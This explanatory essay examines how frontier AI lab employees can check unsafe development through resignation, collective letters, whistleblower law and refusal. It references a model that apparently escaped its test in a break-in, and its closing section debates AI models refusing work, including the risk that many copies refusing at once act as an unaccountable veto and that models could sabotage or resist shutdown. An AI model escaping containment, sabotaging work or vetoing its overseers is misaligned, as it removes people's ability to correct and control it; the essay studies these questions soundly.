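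The day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with uniting three senators with very different views on AI behind one bill. That may give Coxon too much credit, because the summer's break-ins had already alarmed Congress. The New York City Council, which was considering several AI bills, also invited him to testify on 5 October (The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026)).

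Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have changed a model because Coxon left, and Congress had not passed a law regulating frontier AI by early December. His resignation may still matter if one of the bills passes. But an engineer who resigns to influence legislation gives up the job immediately and may wait years for a result, or never see one.

Resigning also removes a worried person who might have noticed the next problem, and can strengthen a competitor. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic within weeks. The most consequential resignations from a frontier lab so far were those of the OpenAI employees who left to found Anthropic, now a frontier lab itself, in 2021. They presented it as a more responsible company, and it has done a lot of safety research,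 but it also became one of the two companies that Coxon accused of racing.

Employees who stay can ask for limits that would apply to every company. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development. They argued that competitive pressure keeps any one company from slowing down alone. A coordinated slowdown would limit substitution better than one company's refusal, because competitors would have to slow down too.

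Signing was also fairly safe, because Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed too. Korbak and colleagues report 394 signatories from OpenAI. This is the best public count of concerned employees, but some people who agreed may not have signed, and some signatories may want the tools for a slowdown without wanting one now. No representative survey of staff across the frontier labs appears to exist. An anonymous survey could show how many employees have seen a serious danger, whether they reported it, and what their managers did.

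### What whistleblower laws cover

Reporting a danger to a regulator can bring in someone with power over the lab, but American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face break-in as an example. If an OpenAI employee had realised beforehand that a model might escape from its test and had warned a government agency, they would have been reporting a danger but perhaps no violation. OpenAI could then have fired them and argued that the law did not protect the warning, without disputing that the danger was real.

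Federal law protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but mainly when they come from employees of the government or of federal contractors or grantees. Some frontier labs have federal contracts, so their staff may sometimes be protected. New York is unusual among the states in protecting some private employees who report dangers that are not illegal. Three newer measures deal with AI specifically. One, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is still a bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) analyse it in detail in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

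| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Protection applies from August 2026 | Proposed in May 2025, not yet law |
| Who is protected | Employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants, among others | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
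| What they can report | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | Violations of the AI Act | Violations of federal law connected with AI, and substantial and specific dangers |
| To whom | Managers, the state attorney general and federal authorities | The company, national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and in some cases the public | Managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |

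The California law is narrow. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety may not count as a covered employee. The danger must also be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If an engineer foresaw an agent breaking into one company's servers and causing $10 million of damage, that danger would not meet the threshold.

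Another provision of SB 53 may prove more useful. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it protects covered employees who report that their company has not done so. The state can therefore enforce a company code that executives could once ignore. The companies still write the frameworks themselves, so they can avoid violations by promising less. The largest developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and must send anyone who reports one monthly updates on the company's response.

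The European law protects only people who report violations. But it requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an engineer who reports a grave danger will often also be reporting a violation. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, opened a confidential channel for such reports in November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco could use it, but if a Californian company then fired them, they would have trouble relying on European employment law.

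The American bill would fill much of the gap by protecting people who report dangers that are not illegal. An employee would only have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and could get their job back with double back pay. But Gitau and colleagues point out that the bill covers a danger only if the company has failed to respond to it appropriately. A company could make a token response and then argue that the employee was not protected.

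The bill also leaves out some of the people and actions that matter most at a frontier lab. It doesn't clearly protect an engineer's equity, and it doesn't protect a foreign employee's visa. It also doesn't cover an engineer who refuses to carry out an unlawful order. It wouldn't cover METR's staff if they worked with a lab without being its contractors. Even if the bill had been law in October, it might not have helped Korbak, because it covers reports to managers and public authorities, and METR is a private organisation.

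Warning the press has usually got faster results than warning regulators, but engineers who do so are poorly protected. The bill would cover a letter like the one Shane Jones sent to the Federal Trade Commission about Microsoft's image generator, but not the same warning given to a reporter. Gitau and colleagues want it to protect public disclosures when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent.

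In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes late in the year. It does not appear to have become law by early December. Sayidali and colleagues argue that both versions would help people too late, because they stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who has already spoken. An engineer who is still deciding may not know that the agreement is unenforceable, or may not want to spend years in court proving it. American financial regulators already punish companies just for imposing agreements that discourage people from reporting wrongdoing, and Congress could apply the same rule to AI companies.

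### Refusal and the value of one engineer

An engineer who refuses to work on a model risks dismissal, and the refusal affects the model only if the lab can't easily give the work to someone else. California law protects employees who refuse to break the law, but building a dangerous model may be legal. No frontier lab is known to have withheld a model because one engineer refused to work on it. Such a refusal might never become public, though, especially if a manager quietly changed the plan.

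The labs compete for a small number of researchers, which should give those researchers some influence. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. A company that would pay that much to recruit a researcher has a strong reason to listen to one who might leave. But the same pay makes leaving more expensive for the researcher, particularly if most of it is in shares they can sell only when the company allows it.

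For most engineers, AI is probably reducing this influence. In December 2025 Anthropic published *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, which included a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and were about 50% more productive as a result. Alphabet said in late 2025 that AI was generating nearly half of its code, which engineers then reviewed. These figures are about a year old, and coding models have improved a lot since.

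If a project needs 400 hours of coding a week and ten engineers share the work equally, the project loses 40 hours a week when one of them refuses to continue. If AI agents do 300 of the 400 hours, each engineer does only ten, and the other nine can make up for one who refuses by each working a little over an hour more. The lab could also simply run more agents.

The calculation wrongly treats all work as interchangeable. In Anthropic's survey, more than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to Claude. Somebody still has to decide what to build, notice when a training run is going wrong and judge whether a strange test result matters. If only two people at a lab can do one of these things well, a refusal by either could still delay a model by months. AI may therefore concentrate influence in a smaller group of senior staff, who also tend to own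 the most shares. Alex Turner tried to recruit such people for his campaign at Google.

Ordinary engineers could still disrupt a lab by leaving together, but the number needed is probably rising. Employees have more influence over tasks that the company or the law reserves for people. If a lab's rules require a named person to approve the safety tests before a release, AI agents can't replace that person's signature, however much of the code they write. The lab could appoint someone more compliant, but it would have to explain the change to anyone who investigated, and the new person would also be responsible for the decision.

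### When the model refuses

If AI agents take over engineers' work, some decisions to refuse work could also pass to them. Anthropic addresses this in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, which describes the values and behaviour it wants the model to have. People who tried to seize power illegitimately have historically needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, officials and employees, who could refuse. Anthropic worries that AI could remove this check by doing those people's work. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" and to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks.

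This idea mainly concerns extreme abuses of power and wouldn't settle an ordinary dispute about whether a model is ready for release. Anthropic also gives Claude fewer options than a human engineer has. Claude may object openly and decline to take part, but it may not sabotage the work or resist being shut down. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without permission, because the company doesn't trust Claude's judgement enough and society has no procedures for such reports.

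Critics can object that those who refuse in this way answer to nobody, as the Pentagon's supporters did when Anthropic refused. An engineer may also know only part of the story, and wrongly stopping a medical AI system could cause deaths, just as wrongly approving a weapon could. The objection is stronger when an AI model refuses, because thousands of copies may do so at once. The nine Google engineers who refused to build the air gap had each made up their own mind, whereas a thousand copies of Claude would be applying the values that one company had trained into them. The appeals court that ruled against Anthropic accepted a version of this concern.

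An engineer who declines to do something leaves other people free to do it. If the engineer explains why, the employer can reconsider, assign the work to someone else or dismiss the engineer. The people accountable for the decision still make it, but they have to make it knowing about the objection. This is also a good reason for forbidding Claude to sabotage work, since nobody can review or overrule a refusal they don't know about.

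That reply is much weaker if most available workers are copies of one model, because their refusal could amount to a veto. A lab could reduce the problem by recording its models' refusals and letting an independent body review the disputed ones, with the power to say that the model was wrong.

The opposite danger is that the refusals are too easy to remove. Anthropic asks Claude to refuse illegitimate requests from Anthropic, but it also trains Claude and could train a more obedient version. A government or a thief who obtained the model might do the same. Retraining a model to help with something seriously wrong would still take time and, at least for now, the cooperation of some human staff. Those people could also refuse, or tell someone outside the company, so whether the model keeps refusing still depends partly on them.
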